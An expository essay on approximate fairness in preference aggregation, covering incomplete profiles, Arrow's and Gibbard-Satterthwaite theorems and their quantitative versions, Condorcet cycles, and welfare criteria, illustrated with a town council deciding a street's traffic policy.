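# Approximate fairness in aggregating people's preferences when information is incomplete

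## What is aggregated, and what may be unknown

Preference aggregation turns what several people want into one outcome that applies to all of them. Social choice theory, a field that spans economics and computer science, studies which conditions a fair procedure should meet and which of them can hold together. Most of its concepts assume complete knowledge of everyone's preferences, which is often unrealistic, as Lang points out in *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge*. Town councils, online discussion platforms and companies that train AI assistants on people's judgements usually know far less, and approximate fairness concerns what they can still guarantee.

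For example, a council must decide whether to close a street to cars, make it one-way, or leave it unchanged. Ten people use the street. Four residents prefer closure, then one-way, then no change. Three shopkeepers prefer no change, then one-way, then closure. Three drivers prefer one-way, then no change, then closure. The council runs an online consultation, but the drivers never log in.

The ten people are the voters and the three policies are the options. A person's ranking orders the options from best to worst. The profile lists every person's preferences, and a voting rule is a function that takes the profile, or what the council knows of it, and returns an outcome, a ranking or a lottery. Rules can disagree even when the profile is complete. Plurality, which counts only first places, selects closure, with four votes to three for each of the other options. A rule that compares the options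 two at a time selects one-way, which beats closure by six to four and no change by seven to three. Without the absent drivers, closure wins both of its comparisons by four to three.

Preferences can also be expressed as approval ballots or utilities instead of rankings. An approval ballot is the set of options a voter accepts, with no order among them. For example, a driver might accept one-way and no change but reject closure. A utility is a number for how good an option is for a person, so utilities show how strongly someone prefers one option to another as well as which they prefer.

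The type of outcome also varies. A lottery is a probability distribution over the options, from which the council draws the policy. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that lotteries could suit an AI assistant that faces a controversial question, since any fixed answer omits something that one side thinks relevant. A committee is a set of k options chosen together, and its members need not be people. For example, if the council wants to read ten of the participants' comments, the ten chosen are a committee.

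### Equal treatment of voters and of options

Two conditions are more basic than almost any other notion of fairness. The first, anonymity, means that the rule treats all voters alike. If a resident and a shopkeeper swap ballots, the outcome stays the same. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, require that the result stay the same however the individuals are reordered. A rule that always follows one shopkeeper violates this condition. The second, neutrality, means that the rule treats all options alike. If "closure" and "one-way" trade places on every ballot, they must also trade places in the outcome. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority for any change to the street violates neutrality.

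Anonymity and neutrality can conflict with the need to pick a single outcome. Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, gives the smallest case, in which two voters have opposite preferences over two options. To name one winner, a rule has to favour either one voter's ballot, which violates anonymity, or one option's name, which violates neutrality. Declaring a tie or tossing a fair coin satisfies both conditions. Committee rules face the same difficulty. According to *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), the rules that fail neutrality are usually those that need some form of tie-breaking, while one rule, Greedy Monroe, violates anonymity because it breaks ties by a fixed order of the voters.

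A designer may sometimes want to treat people unequally. Conitzer and colleagues mention giving more weight to experienced evaluators of an AI system, and leave open whether democratic norms should apply in that setting.

Anonymity also applies only to the ballots that reach the rule. A count of the seven ballots from the street treats all seven alike but gives no weight to the drivers, who submitted none. If one resident answers thirty questions and a shopkeeper answers two, a rule that adds up answers gives the resident fifteen times the shopkeeper's weight, even though it ignores names.

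### Ways in which the profile can be incomplete

The council may have only ordinal information, meaning it knows the order of people's preferences but not their intensity. Both sets of utilities below fit the rankings from the street exactly.

| Voters | Case A: closure / one-way / no change | Case B: closure / one-way / no change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 residents | 10 / 8 / 0 | 10 / 1 / 0 |
| 3 shopkeepers | 0 / 5 / 10 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
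| 3 drivers | 0 / 10 / 6 | 1 / 3 / 2 |
| Average of all ten | 4.0 / 7.7 / 4.8 | 4.6 / 1.9 / 1.5 |

Social welfare, the average utility, is highest for one-way in case A and for closure in case B. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must return the same answer. Distortion measures the resulting loss as the worst-case ratio of the best attainable welfare to the welfare the rule attains.

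In other cases, people have voted on only some of the options. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, describe a discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan on Polis, an open-source platform where participants post comments and agree or disagree with those of others. Participants submitted 197 comments, and the average person voted on 10.57 of them, roughly 5%. A missing vote doesn't indicate disapproval, since the person may never have seen the comment. One cautious approach, which Lang surveys, is to consider every completion of the profile, meaning every way to fill in its missing parts.

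Some people may also be missing entirely. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) models juries, legislatures and the training of language models as decisions based on a finite sample, in which each item is one person's view on one issue. If the sample is random, statistical theory can bound the error. The drivers' absence is not random because they stayed away as a group. A larger consultation that drivers still ignored would repeat the mistake, and its result would seem more reliable.

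Answers can also be noisy. Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's observation that people asked to choose repeatedly between the same two options often change their answer. Noise and disagreement can look alike. A six-to-four split may come from two firm camps, or from ten people who all lean slightly the same way and answer a little erratically. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that common methods for training language models on human comparisons assume the second explanation, treating evaluators as interchangeable and conflicting answers as noisy observations of one shared truth.

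Finally, preferences are private, and people may misreport them. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three evaluators rate an AI system's response from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the ratings are averaged, an honest report from the third evaluator gives 5, while a report of 0 lowers the result to 4, closer to what that evaluator wants. With the median, the result is 6 either way, so the third evaluator gains nothing by exaggerating. Asking more questions does not solve this problem, because people can misreport those answers too.

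### People with no settled preference

In all these cases there is a fact about what the person prefers, but the council fails to learn it. Sometimes there is no such fact. A resident may be unable to rank the closure and the one-way plan, yet not consider them equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses the small improvement test to distinguish this condition from indifference. If a new bench were added to the one-way plan, an indifferent resident would then prefer that plan. A resident who still cannot choose was not indifferent, and the options are incommensurable for that person.

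The evidence that people sometimes lack a preference is suggestive. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment about a polluted beach, with a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. When researchers asked 104 people to choose directly, 48% chose the full clean-up. They gave another 170 people a matching question, which asks what value would make the two programmes equally attractive, and inferred from the answers that 12% would choose the full clean-up. Because the groups were separate, the result shows that the form of the question affects answers, but it does not by itself establish that any particular participant lacked a preference. A more direct sign that someone lacks a preference, which Cailloux and Destercke credit to Danan and Ziegelmeyer, is a willingness to pay a small price to postpone the decision.

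The council's next step depends on why an opinion is missing. If someone has not seen a comment, they would presumably cast some vote on it, and one completion contains that vote. The thesis *Collective decisions with incomplete individual opinions* describes other opinions as "intrinsically incomplete". For these, no completion is the true one, and the answers to further questions may depend mostly on the wording. The council can instead let voters leave pairs of options unranked and use a rule that accepts such ballots.

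### Four meanings of "approximately fair"

Suppose that 100 participants vote on comments and the council will read ten. Fifty-one participants approve one set of at least ten comments, and the other 49 approve a different set of at least ten. Picking the ten comments with the most approvals selects only comments that the 51 approve. Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *Computational Social Choice*: in cities that let residents vote on budget projects and fund the most popular ones, a well-coordinated group has captured a large share of the money.

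The core, a demanding criterion, requires that no group could fill its proportional share of the places in a way that all its members prefer. "Approximately fair" may mean that a committee fully meets a weaker criterion. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, describe a family of such criteria that let a group object only if its members share enough approved options. The quota, the number of voters entitled to one place, is 100/10 = 10. Justified representation (JR) then requires that at least one of the 49 approve at least one chosen comment. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires that at least one of them approve at least four chosen comments, because the 49 make up four full quotas and share at least four approved comments.

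Approximate fairness can also mean keeping a criterion but relaxing it by a numerical factor. In their work on incomplete votes, Halpern and colleagues define α-EJR, under which a group must be 1/α times as large to earn the same claim. With α = 1/2, the 49 participants are guaranteed a member who approves two chosen comments instead of four. Becker and colleagues explain that some approximations of the core require a larger group to object, while others require the group's members to gain more. A factor of two in group size therefore gives a different guarantee from a factor of two in utility.

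A number can also describe a single profile. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) score how stable a rule's ranking is when one candidate drops out. A score of 0.9 means that a withdrawal changes the order of the remaining candidates, on average, by a tenth as much as a complete reversal would. Across 1,070 Scottish local elections, the Borda rule, which awards points by position in each ranking, scored best of the five rules they tested. This result is useful for choosing among rules, but it doesn't guarantee how stable a rule's ranking will be in the next election.

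A rule may instead meet a criterion on most profiles. Defining "most" requires a probability model, and *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas, 2022) uses a cautious one. An adversary picks the worst starting profile, a little random noise disturbs each ranking, and the criterion must then hold with high probability. Such noise easily breaks ties. Consistent with this, *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) bounds the chance that suitable rules violate anonymity or neutrality by a quantity that shrinks as the number of voters grows.

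Other failures persist when a few voters change their minds, because all the neighbouring profiles fail too. If the street had 10,000 users in the same proportions as before, and a few of them changed their minds, plurality would still select closure even though one-way beats both alternatives head to head. Even where noise does help, Flanigan and colleagues find that some rules may need a number of voters exponential in the number of options before the guarantee becomes meaningful, at least when the noise rarely changes opinions drastically.

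The remaining meaning is that a criterion holds with high probability given sampled data. The population's preferences are fixed, and the randomness comes from who answers which question. For yes-or-no issues, Qiu shows that if the random sample is large enough, the measured support for every candidate policy is within ε of its true support, with probability at least 1−δ. Halving ε roughly quadruples the required sample size, and a more flexible set of candidate policies also requires a larger sample.

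These meanings combine in the main guarantee that Halpern and colleagues prove for incomplete votes. Their algorithm returns a committee satisfying α-EJR, a criterion weakened by a factor, with probability at least 1−δ, because the result depends on which votes are sampled. They also ran a refined version on 13 Polis datasets with three committee sizes, simulating 20 votes per person and using software to infer the votes missing from the data. It certifiably reached full EJR in 83% of cases and at least 0.75-EJR in all of them. Someone could call the algorithm approximately fair based on the theorem, the 83% or the 0.75, but each would be a different claim.

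So a claim of approximate fairness means little unless it specifies the criterion, what "approximately" means and what information is assumed. In the street example, closure is the exact majority choice of the seven people who answered, but among all ten it loses to one-way by six to four. This result can't be calculated from the seven ballots without some assumption about the drivers.

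## Why no voting rule meets every fairness condition

With two options and an odd number of voters, majority rule treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always produces a winner. With three options, it can fail to produce one. Suppose one resident, one driver and one shopkeeper are deciding about the street, and this shopkeeper would prefer a pedestrian street to one-way traffic if something has to change.

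| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | closure | one-way | no change |
| Driver | one-way | no change | closure |
| Shopkeeper | no change | closure | one-way |

Closure beats one-way by two votes to one, one-way beats no change by two to one, and no change beats closure by two to one. Whichever policy the council picks, two of the three people prefer the same alternative. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) describes dealing with such cycles as a central problem of voting theory.

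Symmetry alone forces a tie here, as it did for Xia's two voters with opposite preferences over two options. If "closure" becomes "one-way" on every ballot, "one-way" becomes "no change", and "no change" becomes "closure", the resident ends up with the driver's old ballot, the driver with the shopkeeper's, and the shopkeeper with the resident's. Neutrality requires the winner to change with the names, but anonymity requires it to stay the same because the ballots have only changed hands. A rule that meets both conditions must therefore tie all three policies or draw one with equal chances. In practice, most rules break such ties by giving up neutrality. Mossel and Rácz (2011) observe in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* that most common voting rules are anonymous and so cannot always be neutral.

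### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in the early 1950s that majority rule is not the only rule with this kind of trouble. His theorem concerns rules that return a ranking of all the options, possibly with ties, for a finite number of voters and at least three options. It has five premises:

- **All profiles allowed.** Voters may rank the options in any way, and the rule must return a ranking for every profile.
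- **Transitivity.** If the social ranking puts closure at least as high as one-way, and one-way at least as high as no change, it puts closure at least as high as no change.
- **Unanimity.** If every voter ranks closure above one-way, so does the social ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The social order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two. Where the voters place a third option makes no difference.
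- **No dictator.** There is no voter whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows.

No rule satisfies all five premises. The last premise is much weaker than anonymity, since a rule that gives one of the ten street users three votes and everyone else one vote still meets it. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states the equivalent result that, with more than two options, dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy unanimity and independence.

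Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, gives a proof that needs no mathematics beyond keeping careful track of voters' rankings. It assumes the first four premises and shows that some voter must then be a dictator.

*Step 1: If every voter ranks an option b either first or last, the social ranking must also put b first or last.* This holds even if half the voters put b at each end. Suppose the social ranking instead puts some option a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as some other option c. Now suppose every voter moves c above a. Because b is at one end of each ballot, voters can do this without changing how they rank b against a or c. By independence, the social ranking still puts a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, so by transitivity a is at least as high as c. But every voter now prefers c to a, so unanimity requires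 c to be above a, a contradiction.

*Step 2: some voter is pivotal.* Suppose every voter ranks b last, so by unanimity b is last in the social ranking. The voters then move b from last to first on their ballots, one at a time. Once all have done so, b must be first in the social ranking. So at some voter's move b leaves the bottom, and by step 1 it must jump straight to the top. Call this voter the pivotal voter, and call the profiles just before and just after the move "before" and "after".

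*Step 3. The pivotal voter decides every pair that does not include b.* Take any two other options, a and c, and let the pivotal voter rank a above b and b above c. Everyone else keeps b at the same end of the ballot as at the moment of the jump, and orders a and c in any way. Every voter now compares a with b exactly as in "before", when society ranked b last, so society ranks a above b. Every voter compares b with c exactly as in "after", when society ranked b first, so society ranks b above c. By transitivity, society ranks a above c, however the other voters order that pair. By independence, society ranks a above c in every profile where the pivotal voter does.

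*Step 4: the same voter decides the pairs that include b.* Repeating the argument with c in the role of b shows that some voter decides every pair that does not include c, such as a and b. But the pivotal voter from step 2 changed the social order of a and b single-handedly, which would be impossible if someone else decided that pair. The two voters are therefore the same person, who is a dictator.

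Step 2 requires a finite number of voters, since otherwise moving them one at a time might never finish. *Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) proves the theorem another way, but with the same limit. With infinitely many voters, unanimity and independence need not produce an individual dictator.

### What it costs to drop each premise

Steps 1 and 3 rearrange ballots freely, which requires that all profiles be allowed. Real preferences may have more structure. Suppose the policies lie on a line from no change through one-way to closure, and each person likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite. The ten street users have such preferences, which are called single-peaked. Three favour no change, three favour one-way and four favour closure, so when they are ordered by favourite, the two people in the middle both favour one-way. One-way beats closure by 6 to 4, because the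 no-change supporters prefer it to closure, and beats no change by 7 to 3, because the closure supporters prefer it to no change. The median voter's favourite therefore beats every other option. With an odd number of voters, majority comparisons over single-peaked preferences never cycle, and they yield a ranking that meets all the other premises.

The three voters in the cycle cannot be placed on such a line, because single-peaked voters never rank the middle policy last, and in the cycle each policy is some voter's last choice. The council cannot make people's preferences single-peaked, and policies that differ in noise, parking and expense may not fit on one line at all. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) mentions another restriction that works, dichotomous preferences, where people only divide options into good and bad. Someone who likes both of two options, or neither,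 is indifferent between them, so the majority prefers whichever option has more approvals. Ranking options by their approval totals cannot produce a cycle. But an approval ballot fully describes a person's preferences only if they have no finer ones.

Transitivity has fewer defenders. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* quotes Blair and Pollak's judgement that it is "probably the least defensible of the conditions". A council needs a decision and may not need a complete ranking. If it ranks one policy above another only when everyone agrees, and otherwise treats the two as tied, strict preferences are transitive although ties are not, and the rule meets the other four premises. But the rule also gives every person a veto. The ten street users are not unanimous about any pair of policies, so all three policies tie and the rule does not help the council decide.

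Dropping unanimity achieves even less. Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, lists every rule that satisfies independence and transitivity when neither voters nor the rule may declare ties. Each such rule divides the options into blocks and ranks the blocks in an order that no ballot can change. Within a block of three or more options, the rule adopts one voter's ranking or its reverse. Voters can share power only within a block of two. For example, a council could always rank "no change" last and let a majority choose between closing a street and making it one-way. This rule is consistent, but it ranks "no change" last even when every voter prefers it.

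Most rules in use violate independence. This is reasonable to the extent that the position of a third option can carry information. A voter who puts several options between closure and no change may care more about that choice than someone who ranks them side by side. The drawback is that the result between two options can depend on a third that has no chance of winning. Among the ten street users, plurality puts closure ahead of no change by four first places to three. If the three drivers now move one-way from first to last place, no change has six first places and wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about closure and no change.

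Giving up independence also leaves many rules to choose from, and they disagree in the cases where guidance would be useful. In head-to-head counts of the ballots from a 2021 Minneapolis city council election, Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. The official rule, which eliminates the weakest candidates in rounds, elected Worlobah. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) derive a rule from Google's method for ranking web pages. Their rule selects Arab, whose only defeat was the narrowest of the three.

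The council could also draw one of the ten people at random and adopt that person's ranking. That person acts as a dictator, but everyone has the same chance of being drawn. The probability that closure ranks above no change equals the share of people who rank it higher, so a version of independence holds too. However, this method can pass over compromises. Closure wins with probability 40% and one-way with only 30%, although a majority prefers one-way to each of the other options, and a policy that is everyone's second choice would never win. A different random method, called a maximal lottery, avoids this flaw and would choose one-way here with certainty.

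Finally, Arrow's framework admits only rankings. If people report utilities on a common scale, the council can rank policies by average utility. This ranking is transitive, respects unanimity, has no dictator, and compares two policies using only the utilities of those two. But averaging relies on the substantial assumption that one person's 8 means the same as another's. If the council tries to avoid this assumption by rescaling everyone's answers so that their best option gets 10 and their worst gets 0, independence fails again, because when someone's worst option changes, so do the scores of the options in between.

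### Voters who leave options unranked

Arrow's theorem assumes that every voter ranks all the options, but the previous section described people who cannot compare some of them. Endriss and Grandi show that the impossibility no longer holds if voters may submit incomplete but transitive rankings and the outcome may be incomplete too. Their example is the intersection rule, which ranks one option above another only if every voter does and otherwise leaves the pair unranked. Under these conditions, the rule meets Arrow's other requirements without a dictator.

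It resembles the veto rule above because, as Endriss and Grandi prove, the only rules left with three or more options are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the outcome contains only the comparisons on which every member of a fixed group of voters agrees. The group can be a single voter, which makes the rule a dictatorship, or it can include everyone, which is fair to the voters but often leaves nothing decided.

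Requiring the outcome to be slightly more informative brings dictatorship back. Pini and co-authors proved in 2009 that Arrow's conclusion holds for incomplete rankings that must have a top or a bottom, meaning an option at least as good as all the others or one at least as bad as all the others. If two oligarchs submit opposite rankings, they agree on no pair, so the outcome has neither a top nor a bottom. An oligarchy with more than one member therefore fails this requirement. Endriss and Grandi find that only dictatorships remain even under the weaker requirement that each voter's ranking and the outcome compare at least one pair of options. So a council that accepts incomplete ballots can avoid a dictator while keeping independence only if it accepts that the outcome may sometimes compare no options at all.

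### Rules that are almost fair

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a rule fails for at least one combination of voters' rankings. Ten voters can rank three options in 6<sup>10</sup> ways, or about 60 million, and a rule that failed for only one of these would be good enough for a council to use. The practical question is therefore how rare failures can be.

To measure rarity, suppose each voter independently picks one of the six rankings with equal probability. The distance between two rules is then the probability that they give different outcomes. Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and arrow's theorem*, obtained the first answer for rules that satisfy independence exactly. Consider a rule for three options that is balanced, meaning that each option is equally likely to come out above each other one. If its outcome is intransitive with probability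 less than ε, the rule is within Kε of a dictatorship, where K is a constant that does not depend on the number of voters. (A "dictatorship" here includes following one voter's ranking in reverse.)

Mossel removed the requirement of balance and allowed any number k of options. He proved that for every ε there is a δ such that any rule that satisfies independence and is intransitive with probability below δ lies within k²ε of a rule that is never intransitive. The never-intransitive rules are the ones with fixed blocks and dictators described above. In his proof, δ is exp(−C/ε<sup>21</sup>) for some constant C, which is extremely small. For ε = 0.01, the exponent is −C times 10<sup>42</sup>. *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Keller, 2010) improved δ to a constant times ε³ and showed that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01, that is a constant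 times one in a million.

The argument behind Mossel's version extends the idea of a pivotal voter. Independence means that each pair of options has its own vote. Suppose one person has noticeable influence on the vote between closure and one-way, and a different person has noticeable influence on the vote between one-way and no change. Then both are pivotal on a noticeable share of profiles, and some combination of their rankings produces a cycle. If nobody has much influence, the separate votes behave roughly like majority votes, which cycle with a probability that does not approach zero. The remaining rules have either a single influential voter, who must be close to a dictator, or separate votes whose results are nearly fixed in advance.

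The last possibility is why Mossel's theorem includes rules other than dictatorships. Suppose the council has a favourite ranking and reverses a pair only when all ten people disagree with it on that pair. This rule satisfies unanimity and independence exactly and has no dictator. If rankings are random, all ten people disagree with the council on a given pair with probability 1/1,024, so across three pairs the outcome is intransitive at most 0.3% of the time. The rule therefore comes very close to meeting Arrow's conditions, even though it returns the council's favourite ranking on at least 99.7% of profiles. Filmus (2026) uses a similar construction in *Classification aggregation* to show that exact unanimity does not prevent a rule from being close to these useless cases.

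These theorems require independence to hold exactly. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (Nehama, 2018) also lets independence fail occasionally, when a group answers logically connected questions. In the paper's example, a committee will deploy a network protocol only if it is both secure and scalable. A third of the members think it is both, a third think it is only secure, and a third think it is only scalable. Two thirds of the members therefore endorse each criterion, but two thirds oppose deployment. The only reasonable rules that decide each question separately and never produce contradictory answers are oligarchies, which accept a claim only when every member of a fixed group accepts it.

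Nehama proves that allowing rare failures of both conditions adds no useful rules. If each condition fails on less than a fraction Cε⁴/n² of profiles, where n is the number of voters, the rule is within ε of an oligarchy or almost always rejects one of the criteria. The result weakens as n grows, since with ten times as many voters the permitted failure rate is a hundred times lower. Later work removed the dependence on n for rules that still decide each question separately, and Alekseev and Filmus (2025), in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*, extended this to every set of yes-or-no questions with logical constraints. They also found that a rule that treats all questions the same way and is nearly always consistent may be far from every perfectly consistent rule of that kind, but is always close to a perfectly consistent rule that can decide different questions differently.

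So a council that wants to decide each pair separately cannot avoid the limits of Arrow's theorem by accepting near-fairness. But the theorems on near-fairness do not exclude rules such as Borda, which often violate independence. The theorems also assume that votes are random and independent of one another, an assumption that can be tested.

### How often majorities cycle

When voters rank three options uniformly at random, the probability that majority comparisons form a cycle approaches about 8.8% as the number of voters grows. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (Koehler and Mossel, 2020) traces this figure to a 1952 calculation by Guilbaud. Mossel reports a proof that majority rule has the smallest chance of a cycle among balanced rules in which no voter has much influence. Under the same random rankings, cycles are more likely with more than three options.

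Todd and Volić counted how often real elections have a Condorcet winner, an option that would beat each of the others in a one-on-one majority vote. In the table, the averages for the online polls include only polls with a Condorcet winner.

| Data | Contests | Average options | Average voters | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ranked ballots | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.63% |
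| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.69% |
| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 73.62% |

Only 16 of the 1,936 elections in the first three rows, or 0.8%, lacked a Condorcet winner, far fewer than expected under the random model. More than a quarter of the online polls lacked one. Some of these polls must have had ties instead of cycles, since ties are common when few people vote. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a broader collection that also treats Formula 1 seasons and city rankings as elections. In that collection, 86% of elections have a strict Condorcet winner, and another 8% have an option that ties with some rivals but loses to none. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to another, which implies a cycle. Among the city rankings, 37% have a strict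 winner and 28% have an option that ties but never loses, so about 35% have no unbeaten option and therefore contain a cycle.

The random model fails for political elections partly because voters are not independent. They read the same news, talk to one another and often see candidates along a common left–right line. Koehler and Mossel model the first two effects with a parameter β that measures how strongly each person's ranking leans towards everyone else's. For three options and many voters, the probability of a Condorcet winner is (3/2π)·arccos(3/(4β−9)), which is 91.2% at β = 0, about 96% at β = 0.5 and 100% at β = 0.75. When β is below 0.75, a version of Mossel's theorem still holds, so any rule that satisfies independence must have a non-negligible chance of an intransitive outcome or be close to one of the useless rules. When β is above 0.75, the probability that majority rule produces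 a cycle falls exponentially as voters are added.

The council's worry about cycles is therefore mostly theoretical for a national election. A consultation in which thirty people rank nine comments looks more like the online polls, so its organisers should decide in advance what to do if no option beats all the others.

### When people misreport their preferences

So far we have assumed that people vote honestly. In the street example, plurality elects closure, the drivers' last choice, with four votes against three each for one-way and no change. If ties go to the status quo, one driver can switch their vote from one-way to no change and create a four–four tie. The street then stays as it is, which all the drivers prefer to closure.

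The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, shows that every non-dictatorial rule that always names a single winner and lets at least three options win, not just plurality, sometimes gives a voter a reason to misreport. Two ways around this result are similar to those for Arrow's theorem. If preferences are single-peaked and the rule elects the median favourite, a false report can only leave the median where it is or push it further from the voter's own favourite. If the council adopts the top choice of one randomly drawn voter, a false ballot can only hurt the voter who cast it if it is drawn, and has no effect otherwise.

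Like Arrow's theorem, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem leaves open whether failures are too rare to matter. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, measure each voter's manipulation power, which is the probability that, on a random profile, replacing that voter's ranking with another random one produces a result the voter prefers. For three options, if a rule is at least ε away from every dictatorship and from every rule under which only two options can win, the voters' manipulation powers add up to at least a constant times ε⁶. If the rule is also neutral, the bound is a constant times ε².

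Friedgut and colleagues first show that if voters can rarely gain by casting false ballots, the choice between two options can depend only slightly on where voters place the third, so the rule nearly satisfies independence. They then use such a rule to construct a ranking rule that satisfies independence exactly and rarely produces cycles. The quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem apply to this ranking rule, and they imply that the original rule must be close to a dictatorship or to a rule that chooses between only two options.

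For more than three options, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel proved a bound for neutral rules, and Mossel and Rácz removed the neutrality condition. These bounds are "non-negligible" only in the technical sense that the chance of successful manipulation shrinks no faster than polynomially as the numbers of voters and options grow. This rules out an exponentially small chance but still allows a very small one. The Isaksson bound is ε²/(10<sup>9</sup>n⁴m<sup>34</sup>) for n voters and m options, which guarantees a success rate of only about 3 in 10<sup>36</sup> with ten voters, four options and ε = 0.1. Under plurality, Friedgut and colleagues note that a single voter can change the result to their advantage on at most a constant times 1/√n of random profiles, so a hundred times as many voters makes such opportunities at least roughly ten times rarer. Coordinated groups, such as the three drivers,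 would be more dangerous.

Finding a false ranking that gets a voter a better result is computationally hard in the worst case under some rules, including the single transferable vote, which eliminates candidates in rounds. Some researchers have hoped that this difficulty would prevent such lies, but it offers little protection if most cases are easy. With only three options, a voter can try all five false rankings.

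Ignorance is a more realistic obstacle, since a voter must know the other ballots to work out whether a lie would help. *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori, 2025) defines manipulation for voters with limited knowledge. A voter has a reason to lie if the lie would improve the result in at least one situation compatible with what the voter knows and worsen it in none. The voter's knowledge can range from every other ballot, as Gibbard and Satterthwaite assume, to nothing at all.

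A driver who knows nothing about the other nine ballots cannot vote dishonestly under plurality without risking a worse result. If four of the others vote for one-way, four for no change and one for closure, an honest vote elects one-way, while a vote for no change makes that option win instead. But suppose a reliable poll shows that closure will win if the driver votes honestly. Closure is the driver's last choice, so voting for no change cannot make the result worse and may improve it. The driver needs to know only which option is winning, not how each person voted. With three options, this information helps only people whose last choice is about to win. Someone whose second choice is winning cannot make their favourite win by voting for something else.

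Berzi and colleagues find that when voters can foresee the winner, protection against misreporting differs markedly between plurality, Borda and negative plurality, which elects the option with the fewest last places. It also depends strongly on the numbers of voters and options. Keeping interim results secret therefore reduces the incentive to misreport, and an online consultation that displays running totals loses that protection. Even secrecy deters only people who will not misreport if doing so could backfire. A driver who merely thinks closure is likely to win may decide that voting for no change is worth the risk.

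## Fairness as a comparison of people's gains and losses

Arrow's theorem applies when a council knows only how people rank the options. If the council also knows people's utilities, it can weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Suppose option y gives everyone a utility of 2, while option y′ gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Choosing y′ instead of y helps as many people as it harms, and by the same amount. Whether the two options are equally good depends on the welfare criterion, the formula that turns everyone's utilities for an option into one score.

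### Four welfare criteria

The utilitarian criterion adds up the utilities and ranks y and y′ equal, because both average 2. Maximin counts only the worst-off person, who has 2 under y and 1 under y′, so y wins. Nash welfare multiplies the utilities. For one person from each half, the product is 2 × 2 = 4 under y and 3 × 1 = 3 under y′, so y wins again. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) uses the average logarithm of utility, which ranks options the same way as the product and gives 0.69 for y and 0.55 for y′.

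Ge and colleagues also define a criterion that penalises inequality directly. It is average utility minus α times the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the utilities are. The standard deviation is 0 under y and 1 under y′, so y scores 2 and y′ scores 2 − α, and y scores higher for any positive α.

The last three criteria agree on y, but they differ in how large a gain would justify the inequality. Suppose y′ still gives the lower half 1 but gives the upper half more than 3. The utilitarian criterion favours any such y′. Nash welfare favours it only if the upper half gets more than 4, the spread penalty with α = ½ only if they get more than 5, and maximin never favours it.

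The spread penalty can reject a change that harms no one, a defect the other three lack. If ten people have equal utilities and one of them gains a point, the average rises by 0.1 and the standard deviation by 0.3. With α = ½, the score therefore falls by 0.05.

The criteria also rank the street policies differently. In case B from the first section, closure has the highest Nash welfare and the highest average. With a spread penalty of α = 1, one-way ranks first instead. The two policies tie under maximin because each leaves someone with a utility of 1. A common refinement breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst-off people in turn, which ranks one-way first.

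### Levels, differences and ratios

Utilities have no natural unit or zero point, and each criterion requires a different kind of comparison:

- Maximin requires comparisons of levels, to establish who is worse off.
- The sum requires comparisons of differences, such as whether a resident's gain exceeds a driver's loss. It doesn't matter who was better off to begin with.
- Nash welfare requires only ratios between one person's own utilities. Doubling someone's numbers doubles the product for every option and changes no ranking. But each person needs a meaningful zero, such as the utility of reaching no agreement, and all utilities must be positive.
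- The spread penalty requires comparisons of both levels and differences.

In the two-person version of the example, Ann has utility 2 under y and 3 under y′, while Ben has 2 under y and 1 under y′. The table shows which option wins when the council changes the units or zero point it uses to record one person's utilities.

| Change | y: Ann, Ben | y′: Ann, Ben | Sum | Maximin | Nash | Average less ½ × standard deviation |
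|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | tie | y | y | y |
| Ann's utilities × 4 | 8, 2 | 12, 1 | y′ | y | y | y′ |
| Ben's utilities × 4 | 2, 8 | 3, 4 | y | y′ | y | y |
| Ben's utilities + 5 | 2, 7 | 3, 6 | tie | y′ | y′ | y′ |

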